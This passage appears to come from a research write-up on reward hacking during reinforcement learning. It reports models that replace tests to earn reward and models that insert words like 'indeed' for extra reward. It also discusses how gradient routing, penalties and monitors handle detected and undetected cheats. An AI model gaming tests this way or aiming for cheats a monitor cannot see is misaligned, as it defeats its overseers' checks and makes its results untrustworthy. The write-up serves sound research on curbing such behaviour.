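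During training, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of its answers. After the researchers deleted the forget set, it cheated in 1.6% of answers, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning, and it solved about 16 percentage points more of the puzzles in a version where cheating was impossible. When they ignored the flags, updated both sets on every answer and then deleted one, the model solved about as many puzzles but still cheated in about 22% of answers. The flags therefore explain the drop from 22% to 1.6%, but not the better puzzle-solving.

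The undetected cheats never became common in these runs. One likely reason is that the model could still earn full reward by replacing the test, so it gained little by learning another cheat. A penalty removes that option and leaves the undetected cheats as the easiest way to earn reward.

Projected audit correction could have the same weakness as a penalty if some errors never reach an auditor. The correction leaves the growth of acceptance unchanged, so any probability it removes from the audited errors has to go to other accepted answers. Those may be correct or may be errors the auditor can't detect. The experiment with the misleading hint did not test this.

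In six simpler environments with a much smaller model, gradient routing reduced cheating more than penalties did, even when the monitor flagged only 10% of the cheats it could recognise. But the model often did worse at the intended task. A model that cheats in nearly every answer has few honest ones to learn from, and some useful skills may end up in the parameters that the researchers delete. Ward and colleagues chose environments in which penalties were known to fail, so their results don't show how often penalties fail elsewhere.

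The method works only if what the forget set learns from detected cheats also applies to undetected ones. In one environment, the model had to add numbers and could earn extra reward by including words such as "actually" or "indeed". When the monitor recognised only answers containing "indeed", routing removed the habit. When the detectable and undetectable answers were swapped, the trained model still cheated about 60% of the time.
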